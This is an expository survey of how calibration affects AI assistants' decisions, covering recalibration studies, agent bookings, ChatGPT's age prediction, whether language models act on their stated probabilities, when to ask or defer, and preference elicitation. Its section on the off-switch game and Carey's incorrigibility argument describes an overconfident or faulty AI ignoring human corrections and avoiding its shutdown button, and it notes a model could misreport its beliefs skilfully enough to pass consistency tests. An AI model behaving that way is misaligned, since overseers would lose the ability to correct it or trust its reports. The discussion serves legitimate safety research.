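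Recalibration for decisions has been tested on a classifier that assigns photographs of skin lesions to seven categories with about 90% accuracy. In one test, a hospital had to decide whether to treat, and missing a malignant lesion counted as a greater loss than treating a benign one. The hospital's losses were generally much greater than those calculated from the classifier's probabilities. After recalibration, the two nearly matched.

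In a further test with 500 randomly generated sets of payoffs, each with three actions, recalibration again brought expected and real losses closer together but improved the decisions only slightly. The benefit was smaller with 1,000 categories of everyday images.

A decision-calibrated forecast can still contain errors like the one at 80%. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues, 2025) shows that a decision maker who knows only that a forecast is decision calibrated gets the best guaranteed expected utility by acting as if it were true. The decision maker can't tell from decision calibration alone where any remaining errors are or in which direction to correct them.

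### Task calibration error in language models

*Task-Aware Calibration* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to language models. Its task calibration error (TCE) is the average extra loss from acting on a model's own probabilities instead of recalibrated ones. If the three cases in the first table were equally common, the ECE would be 0.21 and the TCE would be 2/3 of a unit of utility per user. All of the TCE would come from users whose stated probability is 85%.

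The researchers sampled 20 replies per question from each of four small open models in the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families. They sorted the replies into a fixed set of answers, such as the scores from 0 to 4, to estimate each model's probabilities. A program then chose the answer with the lowest expected loss, once using these probabilities and once using recalibrated ones.

The task closest to an assistant's work is When2Call, in which a model must decide whether to call a tool, ask for more information or decline. Every wrong choice counts as one error, so a TCE of 0.061 means that 6.1 percentage points of the error rate are avoidable.

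| Model | TCE | Accuracy with the model's own probabilities | Accuracy after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.061 | 51.1% | 60.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.034 | 68.9% | 74.4% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.018 | 73.0% | 74.1% |
| Qwen 3 30B | 0.035 | 74.6% | 78.6% |

The model with the highest TCE gained the most and the one with the lowest gained the least. Three of the four gained more than their TCE, perhaps because the researchers estimated TCE with coarse bins, which can hide errors. Accuracy also varied by about two to four points between test splits, so Qwen 3 4B's gain could be noise. On exam questions, the gains followed TCE less closely. Gemma 3 4B had a TCE of 0.085 but gained under 3 points, while Gemma 3 12B had a TCE of 0.040 and gained nearly 10.

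Across all tasks and models, TCE correlated strongly with how much recalibration reduced the loss, and ECE mostly did not. Some correlation is expected for TCE because it is defined as an estimate of that reduction. The result for ECE is more useful, because developers often use ECE to decide whether a model needs recalibrating.

A model can have a low TCE without being useful. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, four models could answer or abstain, and wrong answers were penalized. Three of them scored between −0.18 and −0.20 when they acted on their own probabilities. Recalibration raised all three scores to zero and eliminated the losses from miscalibration, but it did so by making the models abstain on every question.

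TCE also depends on the payoffs used to calculate it. When2Call counts a needless question and a needless tool call as equally bad, but in a booking service, an unwanted non-refundable ticket is much worse than an unnecessary question. The same model with the same probabilities would have a different TCE in that service, so the service's developers would have to measure it there.

### Errors that build up over several choices

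The measures so far treat each decision as separate. Hu and Wu, for example, add up the losses from the same kind of decision repeated many times. But when an agent arranges a whole trip, its choices depend on each other, and small errors can combine into a large one.

Suppose a trip is worth 10 to the user if the assistant guesses every detail correctly (the date, the airport, the fare type and so on) and −30 if any guess is wrong. The assistant is 95% sure of each guess, but each has a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others. The assistant therefore puts the probability that all n guesses are right at 0.95ⁿ, when it is actually 0.90ⁿ.

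| Number of guesses | Assistant's probability that all are right | True probability | Utility it expects from booking | Utility it gets if it books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 90% | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 90% | 81% | 6.1 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 86% | 73% | 4.3 | −0.8 |
| 5 | 77% | 59% | 1.0 | −6.4 |
| 6 | 74% | 53% | −0.6 | −8.7 |

When a booking depends on one guess, the 5-point error does not change the decision, because 90% and 95% are both above the 75% threshold. When it depends on three guesses all being right, the same error makes the assistant book when it should not, and with five the regret is 6.4 per trip. With six, the assistant's own probability that all are right falls below 75%, so it does not book and the regret is zero again. Testing each guess separately against the 75% threshold would show no regret.

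Even perfectly calibrated probabilities for each guess don't determine the probability that a plan relying on all of them will work. If each of five guesses is right 90% of the time, the probability that all are right can be anywhere from 50% (if the errors never coincide) to 90% (if they always do). Booking then yields between −10 and 6 on average. An assistant that multiplies the probabilities assumes the guesses are independent, which is often wrong for facts about the same person.

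Several decisions may also depend on a single belief. Suppose the assistant books a flight, a hotel and a train, each with the original payoffs, and the user wants all three only if a meeting goes ahead. The assistant puts the probability of the meeting at 85%, but the true probability is 70%. The expected loss is 3 × 2 = 6, the same as for three unrelated bookings with the same error. But all three bookings now fail together 30% of the time, losing the user 90, whereas three independent bookings would all fail only 2.7% of the time. However, correcting the one belief would prevent all three mistakes.

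An assistant's own actions can also bias the evidence it later uses. If it books a non-refundable ticket that the user did not want, she may use the ticket because she cannot cancel it. If the assistant records this as her choice, and treats each such choice as tripling the odds that she prefers non-refundable fares, its probability rises from 85% to 94%. It should have stayed at 85%, because using a ticket she could not cancel is not evidence that she prefers these fares. The next booking will then look safer than the last, and a record of uncancelled bookings will seem to confirm this.

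### Unequal losses in ChatGPT's age prediction

ChatGPT's deployed age prediction system acts on a hidden attribute, and its two possible errors have very different consequences. OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025) announced that the company would use the under-18 version whenever it was not confident about a user's age or had incomplete information. OpenAI chose this default because it puts safety ahead of privacy and freedom for teenagers, according to its *Teen safety freedom and privacy*.

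OpenAI's age prediction system began to roll out on consumer plans in January 2026. A separate model estimates whether an account probably belongs to a minor, using signals such as the account's age, the times of day the user is active, usage patterns and the user's stated age, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). The teen version restricts content such as graphic violence and sexual role play. Since August, the system has placed accounts whose users it estimates to be under 18 in ChatGPT for Teens, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026).

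The default for uncertain cases follows from the same threshold formula. Let M be the cost of treating a minor as an adult and A the cost of treating an adult as a minor. The teen version has the higher expected utility when

P(minor) > A / (A + M)

If M were nine times A, the threshold would be 10%. An adult with a 15% estimated probability of being a minor would then get the teen version, despite an 85% estimated probability of being an adult. An account with no history would also get that version if more than 10% of all accounts belonged to minors, because its probability would be the base rate. The 10% is only an illustration, since OpenAI's announcements give neither a threshold nor a ratio of M to A.

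With a threshold that low, the errors that change decisions are among small probabilities. If the system states a 60% probability that a user is a minor and the true figure is 40%, the account goes to the teen version either way. If it states 5% for a group of users and 15% of them are minors, it admits them all to the adult version, when the teen version would have been the better choice for the group. The ECE could easily stay low despite this error if most accounts belong to obvious adults.

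ChatGPT's age-detection system has made both kinds of error. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the system at times classed about 12% of minors as adults. That would be about 12 million of the roughly 100 million minors who use ChatGPT each week. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults wrongly stuck in the teen version.

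Even a perfectly calibrated system places some minors in the adult version, because of the accounts given a 5% probability of belonging to a minor, one in twenty does. The 12% error rate for minors therefore does not show that the probabilities were miscalibrated. Lowering the threshold would catch more minors but also restrict more adults. Whether the threshold is right depends on how harmful each kind of error is as well as on the probabilities, and the error rate for minors does not measure how many adults are wrongly restricted.

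The two errors also differ in how easily users can reverse them. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, a help page, acknowledges that the predictions are imperfect and can move an account to the teen version even if its owner has given an adult date of birth. Adults can usually restore their access by sending a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside verification company, after which OpenAI stops predicting their age. A minor mistaken for an adult has little reason to report the error. The adults' ability to restore access makes A smaller, which justifies a lower threshold, but A is still not zero, since some of the adults in TechRadar's report considered the check itself an invasion of privacy.

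## Whether models act on the probabilities they state

An assistant can turn a language model's probability into an action in two ways. In the first, the model states a probability and a program chooses the action, for example by booking the fare whenever the probability is above 75%. In the second, the model receives the request, the calendar and the payoffs, and chooses the action itself.

In the first design, miscalibration directly affects the decision, as it did when the assistant stated 85% for users of whom 70% wanted the fare. In the second, the model might state 85% when asked for a number and still decline to book, or state 40% and book anyway. A developer who has checked the stated probabilities on a reliability diagram may then still know little about which tickets the assistant will buy.

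*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared the two designs on the same questions. Ten models could answer or abstain. A correct answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned 0, and a wrong answer lost the number of points set in the prompt. With a penalty of 10 points, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 91%. With a penalty of 100, it must be above 99%. The models hardly changed how often they abstained as the penalty rose from 0.1 to 100. Their stated confidence also stayed about the same, as it should have, because the questions were no harder. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

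The researchers then had a program apply the correct threshold to each model's stated confidence. The table gives average scores on Humanity's Last Exam for penalties of 10 or more, scaled by the size of the penalty.

| Model | Model decides | Program decides |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5 mini | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning | −0.61 | −0.03 |

The program did better for all ten models, but its scores were still negative, below the 0 it would have scored by abstaining on every question. The stated confidences were far too high, with ECEs between 0.47 and 0.85, so the program answered many questions it should have skipped. The OpenAI and Google models in this test were cheaper versions from 2025, and larger ones may respond better to penalties.

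### What an action can reveal

A program that receives only a model's stated probability cannot use information the model left out of it. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) devised a test for such omissions. They ask a model for a probability in one conversation and a decision about the same case in another, so that the stated probability cannot influence the decision. They then compare both with the truth.

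Suppose a model states 60% for 100 users, and in separate conversations it books the fare for half of them. (These figures are invented.)

| Model's action | Users | Want the fare | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| Does nothing | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| All | 100 | 60 | 60% |

The stated probability is perfectly calibrated, but the model's actions provide more information. Something in the users' requests or calendars affected the model's choice but not the probability it stated. With the usual payoffs (a gain of 10 or a loss of 30), a program that used the 60% would book for nobody and gain nothing. The model's own bookings gain an average of 2 each, or 1 per user overall.

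If the stated probability included all the model's information about what users want, the shares in the first two rows would differ only by chance. This holds for any payoffs the model acts on, even if its choices are partly random, so the researchers do not need to know the payoffs. They must assume, however, that the payoffs depend only on the action and what the user actually wants. Otherwise any pattern of choices would be consistent with any belief, because the model's payoff from booking could be higher for some users than for others.

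The second requirement is that the model's choices move steadily with the probability it states. If the only actions are to book or do nothing, the share of users for whom the model books should never fall as the probability rises. With three actions, the share for a middle option such as deferring can rise and then fall. Yamin and colleagues therefore give each action a score for how much more it is worth when the condition is present than when it is absent. The average score of the chosen actions should rise with the stated probability. Nobody knows the model's real scores, so a program searches for any set that would satisfy this requirement.

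The researchers prove that a model passes both tests exactly when its choices could have come from a roughly rational decision maker who held the stated beliefs. A model that misreported its beliefs skilfully enough could also pass, so passing does not prove that the model holds the beliefs it states.

### Results in four medical settings

Yamin and colleagues ran the tests on 200 cases in each of four settings. Two used real patient data, on structural heart disease and diabetes. The other two, on fever and crying in children, used cases drawn from probability models that a paediatric expert had built. The language models could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

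All four models failed the first test in all four settings, because their actions contained information about the diagnosis that the stated probabilities lacked. To measure this extra information, the researchers trained a statistical model to predict the diagnosis from the stated probability, then added the action as an input and recorded how much the mean squared error fell.

| Model | Average fall in error | 95% interval |
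|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 1.3% to 8.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | −4.8% to 15.1% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | −1.2% to 13.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 6.1% to 24.3% |

In the invented example, knowing the action reduces the error from 0.24 to 0.20, or by 17%. Llama 4 Scout, the weakest model, therefore left about as much information out of its stated probabilities as the model in that example, and the stronger models left out about a third as much. These are averages, and the results differed widely between settings. For heart disease, knowing the action reduced the error by 10% with GPT-5 at high reasoning and by 22% with DeepSeek R1.

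Recalibrating the stated probabilities did not help the models pass, and it cannot reduce grouping loss either. Rounding may explain part of the gap, because a model can act differently in cases to which it gave the same probability.

The models did better on the second test. In nine of the 16 combinations of model and setting, the model's choices clearly moved in a consistent direction as its stated probability changed. Six more combinations were compatible with a weaker version of this requirement. Only Llama 4 Scout in the fever setting clearly violated it, and by a small margin.

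### Bets and contracts

Models from 2024 and 2025 often bet against their own stated probabilities. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven models for the probability of events listed on Metaculus, a forecasting site. They then showed the models the market's odds and asked them to bet. A model that states 70% when the market implies 45% should bet that the event will happen. No model bet in the direction of its stated probability more than 79% of the time, and the GPT-4o models bet the opposite way more than half the time.

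Most of these models could bet correctly. With a fair coin and unfair odds, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro bet perfectly. Each model also mostly chose the same side under two different sets of instructions, so the bets were not random. Treating the market's odds as evidence, as the models may have done, would not by itself reverse a bet. A model that moved from 70% partway towards the market's 45% should bet less, but still on the same side.

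Pal and colleagues found a milder mismatch when models could search for an answer or had to respond to a user who challenged their answer. Models tended to search more when their confidence was low and to defend their answers when it was high, but both tendencies were moderate. Across all the experiments, better calibrated models were hardly more consistent. The average correlation was 0.17, which is very uncertain because it is based on seven models.

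*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found much closer agreement between models' stated probabilities and their decisions. The researchers offered each model a series of nine programming contracts, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. Before each contract, the model estimated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. The tasks were chosen so that each model could do half of them. Every model overestimated its chances, and its decisions were roughly rational given those estimates. As a result, GPT-4.1 made almost no profit.

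One likely reason for the difference is that Barkan and colleagues asked for the estimate and the decision together, whereas Pal and colleagues asked for them separately. An estimate already in the conversation can influence the decision that follows.

Even in the contract experiment, experience changed Claude Sonnet 3.5's choices more than its estimates of success. By the fifth contract, the model was accepting only about half of the offers and its profits had risen, but its average estimate had fallen much less than its acceptance rate. Barkan and colleagues interpret this as risk aversion. The model may also have learned something from its failures that its estimates did not fully reflect. Either way, a program that accepted every contract with an estimate above 50% would probably have accepted more contracts and earned less.

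### The payoffs implied by a model's choices

A choice depends on payoffs as well as probabilities, so a model might act sensibly on its stated probability while pursuing payoffs that nobody gave it. An assistant that books a ticket only when it states at least a 60% probability that the user wants it acts as if an unwanted ticket does 1.5 times as much harm as a wanted one does good. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses this reasoning to estimate how GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout weighed missed diagnoses, false alarms and deferrals in the same four medical settings. The researchers also asked the models to state these weights directly.

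The table shows how often each model's decision was the best one given its stated probability and three sets of costs. For the last column, the researchers put the model's own probability, taken from a separate conversation, into the prompt and estimated the costs again.

| Model | Costs it reported | Costs fitted to its choices | Fitted costs, probability in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% | 100% |
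| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% | 87% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41% | 73% | 95% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% | 85% |

The costs that the models said they assigned to errors were poor guides to their decisions. The fitted costs have an advantage in this comparison because the researchers chose them to match the decisions, but they also helped predict how the models would respond to new instructions about costs. Those instructions had mixed success, and GPT-5's weighing of outcomes moved in the wrong direction in 12.5% of cases at high reasoning and 25% at minimal reasoning.

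Putting a probability in the prompt made the models' decisions more consistent, but the models also deferred less, as if deferring had become a worse outcome. A developer who puts a better probability in an agent's prompt may therefore also change how the agent weighs the outcomes.

The fitted costs are based on the assumption that the model acts on the probabilities it states. Random errors in those probabilities made little difference in the researchers' simulations. A consistent error would be harder to detect. If a model acted on 75% whenever it stated 60%, part of that gap would show up in the fitted costs, and the model would appear to weigh the costs unusually.

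### Dollar values for one person's preferences

These experiments all concern diagnoses, world events or the model's own chance of success, so none tests whether an assistant acts on its beliefs about its user. The closest evidence is in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, where Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a written description of a person's preferences and asked how many dollars flights, apartments and hotel rooms were worth to that person.

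They asked in two ways. One question was the most the person would pay for an item. The other presented two items with prices and asked how much the second price would have to change for the person to be indifferent between them. Suppose a model's answers to the first question are $400 for flight A, which costs $300, and $450 for flight B, which costs $380. Flight A leaves the person $100 better off and flight B $70, so the price of B would have to fall by $30. If the model's answer to the second question is that the price of B would have to rise by $20, the first method favors flight A and the second favors flight B.

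Ford and colleagues asked 300 such questions 15 times each, so that random variation would largely average out. They then looked for the dollar values that best fitted each model's average answers, allowing any value for any item. They tested each model on three descriptions in each of three domains, for a total of nine tests. Five models failed all nine, and Qwen 3.6 27B failed four.

| Model | Typical error, flights | Typical error, hotels | Reversed choices |
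|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $17 (5%) | $109 (20%) | 6 of 48 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $8 (2%) | $104 (19%) | 4 of 48 |
| GPT-5.5 | $15 (4%) | $106 (19%) | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | $18 (5%) | $198 (36%) | 5 of 48 |

The percentages are relative to listed prices. A choice is reversed when the two methods clearly favoured different offers. The flight errors are small enough that an assistant would often choose the same flight by either method. The hotel errors are much larger, though that part of the test used only three kinds of room. Newer and stronger models did not clearly do better, since Claude Opus 4.8 had the most reversals.

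Judgements of value affect the decision threshold more directly than the probability. Suppose an assistant also relies on the model for its payoffs. If the model's answer to one question gives a loss of 30 for an unwanted ticket and its answer to another gives 15, with a gain of 10 in both cases, the threshold for booking falls from 75% to 60%. A perfectly calibrated probability of 70% would then lead to a booking only after the second question.

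Ford and colleagues collected no answers from people, so they could not tell which method was closer to what a real person would pay. People are also inconsistent about such amounts, and the models might be no worse than they are. The test also assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the person at every price, which would not hold for someone on a tight budget.

### Probabilities that do not add up

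A model's probabilities can also conflict with each other. The probability that a user wants the fare and the probability that she does not should sum to 100%. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration: Do a Typed-Decision Model's Probabilities Obey the Probability Axioms?*, tested this on 480 pairs, each made up of a statement about a short text and its negation. For the commercial product TypeSafe Jev, the sums were off by 6.4 points on average. For Qwen3.8-27B, they were off by 12.2 points with verbalised probabilities and 29.3 with token probabilities. Based on its token probabilities, Qwen rejected both the statement and its negation in 196 of the 480 pairs.

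Even a 6-point gap between a model's answers to two forms of the same question can change a decision. If a model gives 78% for "she wants the fare" and 28% for "she does not", the second answer implies a 72% chance that she wants it. An assistant with a booking threshold of 75% would book the fare after the first question but not after the second. A reliability diagram based on only one form of the question would not show this conflict.

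Some models do better. Li, He and Li cite a comparison in which GPT-5's probabilities for the two sides of a question summed to almost exactly 100%. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) measures incoherence by the guaranteed profit someone could make by betting against a model's forecasts at its own odds. For GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts about shares, that profit averaged about 0.2% of the money staked, and it varied across 15 models.

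More complicated rules are harder to satisfy. In the calendar example, the 60% who want the fare must equal the average of 33% (when the meeting is tentative) and 75% (when it is not), weighted by how common each case is. When Yamin and colleagues tested this rule on diagnoses, all four language models usually broke it by more than a simple statistical model did. Models that had done well on the tests of belief and action did not necessarily do well on this one.

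### Whether a stated probability is good enough

These failures could mean that the probability a model states has little connection to what it does. The bets in Pal and colleagues' study fit that interpretation, as do the models that ignored penalties. So does a result in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), where a model moving through a grid sometimes failed to act on information available inside the model.

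Smolin and Wilder (2026) provide the best evidence on the other side in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They treat a belief as a hidden quantity that every answer reflects with some noise. For each case, they asked a model 16 questions, including requests for a probability, decisions with a given threshold, and bets. They then tested whether a single number per case, inferred from some of the answers, could predict the others.

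The most capable models' decisions could be predicted from their answers, including the probabilities they stated. The predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The stated probability alone provided over 90% of the predictive power above chance that all the other answers provided together. GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model from 2026, also acted at close to the threshold it was given, whether the prompt described the choice as a threshold, as costs of errors or as a bet. Weaker models often required a higher probability before acting when the same choice was described as a bet.

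One of the three subjects was Werewolf, a game in which players hide their roles, and the model had to judge whether another player was the werewolf. This is closer to judging a user's hidden intentions than making a diagnosis is, although the players were all language models.

The strongest models' stated probabilities seem to be good evidence of what drives their yes-or-no choices, but weaker models' probabilities need checking first. The evidence for the models' judgements of value is worse, since recent models still failed Ford and colleagues' tests. Stated probabilities can predict a model's choices even if they are wrong about the user. A model whose probabilities were all 15 points too high could score as well on Smolin and Wilder's main measure as one whose probabilities were accurate. If it acted on those numbers, letting it choose would not protect against miscalibration, as the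 contract experiment showed.

The two designs can still differ for a single user, because a model's belief depends partly on how it reasons in a given run. Smolin and Wilder sampled several lines of reasoning about the same case from two models. Differences between the lines of reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in the stated probabilities. A probability usually predicted a decision better when both followed the same reasoning. A developer who wants to know why an assistant booked a ticket should ask for the probability in the run that made the booking. To test whether the stated probability leaves something out, the developer should take the probability and the decision from separate runs, and also needs a record of what the user wanted.

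## Deciding whether to ask the user or defer

An assistant that is unsure whether a user wants the non-refundable fare can ask her. Suppose that a question costs 1 unit of utility for the interruption, that she always answers correctly, and that the assistant books only if she agrees. If p is the probability that she wants the fare, the expected utility of asking is

EU(ask) = 10p − 1

because a wanted ticket gains 10 and the assistant never buys an unwanted one. Booking without asking is still worth 40p − 30, so asking is better when

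10p − 1 > 40p − 30, which means p < 29/30 ≈ 0.967

Asking also beats doing nothing when p is above 10%, so the assistant should ask when p is between 10% and 96.7% and book immediately only when p is higher.

This third option changes which errors are expensive. The table returns to the three wrong probabilities from the choice between booking and doing nothing.

| Stated | True | Regret with two actions | Action when it can ask | Utility it gets | Regret when it can ask |
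|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 70% | 2 | asks | 6 | 0 |
| 97% | 80% | 0 | books | 2 | 5 |
| 40% | 70% | 0 | asks | 6 | 0 |

An assistant that states 97% calculates an expected value of 8.7 for asking and 8.8 for booking, so it books. At the true probability of 80%, asking is worth 7 and booking 2. This overconfidence did no harm when there were only two actions, but it now lowers the expected value by 5 per user. The error at 85% has become harmless, because the assistant asks and the answer corrects it.

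Underconfidence does much less harm than overconfidence. A needless question never loses more than 1, whereas an assistant that books when it should have asked loses 30(1 − q) − 1, where q is the true probability. If asking loses c and an unwanted ticket loses L, the assistant should book without asking only when the remaining doubt, 1 − p, is below c/L, which is 3.3% here. The decision depends on small differences near 100%, where models' verbalised probabilities are coarse. When Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100% confidence in its own answers, it was right 79% of the time. If it were equally overconfident about users' wishes, an assistant that trusted it would gain 1.6 per booking on average, compared with 6.9 if it asked first.

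Asking also limits the harm from calibrated probabilities that hide differences between users. In the grouping-loss example, the model gave a probability of 80% for groups whose true rates were 99% and 61%. Telling the groups apart raised the gain per user from 2 to 4.8 when the assistant could not ask, but only from 7 to 7.35 when it could.

### The off-switch game

Letting a user approve a purchase is a form of deference. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied when a machine would choose to defer. A robot is considering an action whose utility for a human, U, it does not know. It can act immediately, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch it off. A rational human allows the action exactly when U is positive, so the robot's gain from deferring is

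E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

The first term is the expected utility if the human blocks every harmful action, and the second is the expected utility if the robot relies on its own judgement. For the flight, U is 10 with probability p and −30 otherwise, so above the 75% threshold the gain is 10p − (40p − 30) = 30(1 − p). That is 6 at a probability of 80% and 0.9 at 97%. An assistant whose probability is 97% therefore won't ask the user if asking lowers utility by 1.

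Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the gain from deferring to a rational human is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. The robot needs no separate rule telling it to obey, because its goal is to satisfy the human's preferences and it treats her decision as evidence about them. The gain shrinks to zero as the robot becomes certain whether the action is good.

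People make mistakes, however. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off. Suppose the flight user gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, whatever she wants. Deferring is then worth 9p − 3(1 − p) = 12p − 3, before subtracting anything for asking. At a true probability of 80%, that is 6.6, compared with 2 for booking. But an assistant that states 97% calculates 8.64 for deferring and 8.8 for booking, so it would book without consulting her even if nothing were subtracted for asking.

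For a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the paper derives a general formula:

gain from deferring = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows the action, and π′(U) is how steeply that probability rises with U. A correction is a decision that overrules the robot's best guess. Greater uncertainty favours deferring if the human's decisions respond to U. Deferring is less favourable when the robot has a strong opinion about the action or when corrections are frequent.

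Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied the robot's uncertainty and found that average utility was highest when the variance of its beliefs matched that of the correct posterior. More uncertainty than that made the robot readier to defer but less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from. They conclude that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one ineffective, so the right amount of deference requires calibration.

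### What happens if the robot's model is wrong

Carey (2017) argues in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that the guarantee fails when people most need an off switch. The guarantee assumes that the robot has the right prior and correctly represents how the human's utility depends on what the robot does not know.

In Carey's example, an action is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50 to the human, and a safe alternative is worth 1. The human knows the action's true value. In 10% of robots, a programming error reverses a sign, so that the −50 appears as +54. A faulty robot assigns the risky action a value of at least 2 whatever the human tells it, so her instructions cannot change its choice. There is a 5% chance that the robot is faulty and the action is worth −50, which subtracts 2.5 from the expected utility. The human's instructions cannot make up for that, since the best possible outcome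 is worth only 2. A flight assistant that stated a probability of 100% would have a similar problem, because it would assign no value to any answer from the user.

Carey compares this with a robot that programmers have hard-coded to shut down on command. The human can then order the safe action and shut down any robot that disobeys, for an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. The losses return if a faulty robot can avoid the situation in which the shutdown button is available.

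One reply, which Carey attributes to Milli and colleagues, is to have the robot follow the human's instructions for a fixed number of steps and check whether its model predicts them. The flight assistant could ask about the first ten bookings to which it assigns a 97% probability of approval. Users would refuse at least two of the ten 62% of the time if the true probability were 80%, but 3% of the time if it were 97%. Carey answers that the robot remains exposed to every kind of error the check does not cover. For example, checking ten flight bookings would do little to test the assistant's probabilities for hotels.

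A later paper, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), argues that no single reward function can satisfy all five standard criteria for accepting correction across the problems it considers. Instead of deriving deference from a single calculation of expected utility, it keeps separate objectives and ranks safety above the task, so that no expected gain on the task can outweigh safety. In the flight example, an assistant with a fixed rule to ask before any irreversible purchase would gain 7 when the true probability is 80%, whatever probability it stated. However, it would also ask needless questions of users whose wishes really are near certain.

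### Choosing questions by expected information gain

"Do you want this fare?" settles the matter when there is one fare. With ten products or hundreds of flights, the assistant needs questions that rule out many possibilities at once. The usual criterion is expected information gain, which the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed in 1956. It measures uncertainty by entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, in bits, and scores a question by how much the answer should reduce it:

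EIG(question) = H(before) − average H(after), over the possible answers

Ten equally likely products have an entropy of 3.32 bits. A yes-or-no question that splits them five and five yields 1 bit if the answer is reliable. A question about one particular product yields only 0.47 bits, because the answer will probably be no. Each yes-or-no question yields at most 1 bit, so reliably identifying one of the ten products takes at least four questions in the worst case.

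The information gain from a question also equals the uncertainty about the user's answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the assistant already knew the preference. If users answer the five-against-five question wrongly 10% of the time, the gain falls from 1 bit to 0.53. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that wants to learn a user's taste in films and asks about ice cream. The assistant cannot predict the answer, but the gain is zero because the answer has nothing to do with films.

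Expected information gain doesn't account for payoffs. Suppose the probability that a user wants the fare is 30%, and asking a question would move it to either 10% or 50% with equal chance. The expected gain is 0.15 bits. But neither answer raises the probability to the 75% threshold for booking, so the question is worthless for choosing between booking and doing nothing.

### All-or-nothing answers

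Piriyakulkij, Kuleshov and Ellis (2023), in *Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning*, used expected information gain to improve GPT-4's questions. They set up 150 shopping tasks, each with ten products of one type, such as HDMI cables, and a simulated customer who wanted one of them. Before each turn, GPT-4 proposed eight yes-or-no questions. It also scored each product against each possible answer, giving 1 if they were consistent and 0 if not. A program outside the model used these scores as likelihoods to compute the posterior, then asked the question with the lowest expected entropy.

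This method found the right product more often after three questions than two methods that simply prompted GPT-4 did after four. All the methods used the same program to infer the product, so the advantage came from the questions.

The scores of 0 are a weakness because a single wrong one eliminates the product the customer wants, however strong the later evidence for it. The table compares this with using likelihoods of 0.9 and 0.1, in an example where the right product and one rival start out equally likely. The customer's first answer points to the rival, and the next two point to the right product.

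| After | Right product : rival, scores of 1 and 0 | Right product : rival, likelihoods of 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No answers | 1 : 1 | 1 : 1 |
| One wrong answer | 0 : 1 | 1 : 9 |
| One wrong, one right | 0 : 0 | 1 : 1 |
| One wrong, two right | 0 : 0 | 9 : 1 |

With the graded likelihoods, the right product recovers to a probability of 90%. With all-or-nothing scores, the wrong answer permanently removes the right product and the next answer removes its rival, so no product is left. If one answer or judgement in ten is wrong, all-or-nothing scores eliminate the right product for 34% of customers over four questions. But graded likelihoods need two right answers to separate two products with more than 96.7% probability, while all-or-nothing scores need one.

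The experiment probably understates this problem, because GPT-4 also played the customer and would often have misread a product description the same way in both roles.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty of Thoughts*, looked further ahead with a program that builds a tree of possible questions and answers up to three steps deep, then picks the question with the highest expected total reward for reducing uncertainty. Across five models and five sets of problems, the success rate was on average 38.1% higher, in relative terms, than with direct prompting. With the method, GPT-4 solved 67.3% of troubleshooting cases when it had a known list of faults, up from 43.7%. The method rules out possibilities entirely, which Hu and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic, since a patient without a fever may still have COVID-19.

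### Keeping the beliefs in a separate model

*Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) describes OPEN, a system that divides the work between GPT-4 and a separate Bayesian model. GPT-4 first lists ten features that might matter in a news article, such as whether it discusses science, and ranks them by importance. Once the conversation begins, only the Bayesian model estimates what the user wants. It holds a distribution over the user's weight on each feature, initially wider for the features ranked higher. It picks the comparison between two kinds of article that has the highest expected information gain, and GPT-4 turns this into a question with example articles.

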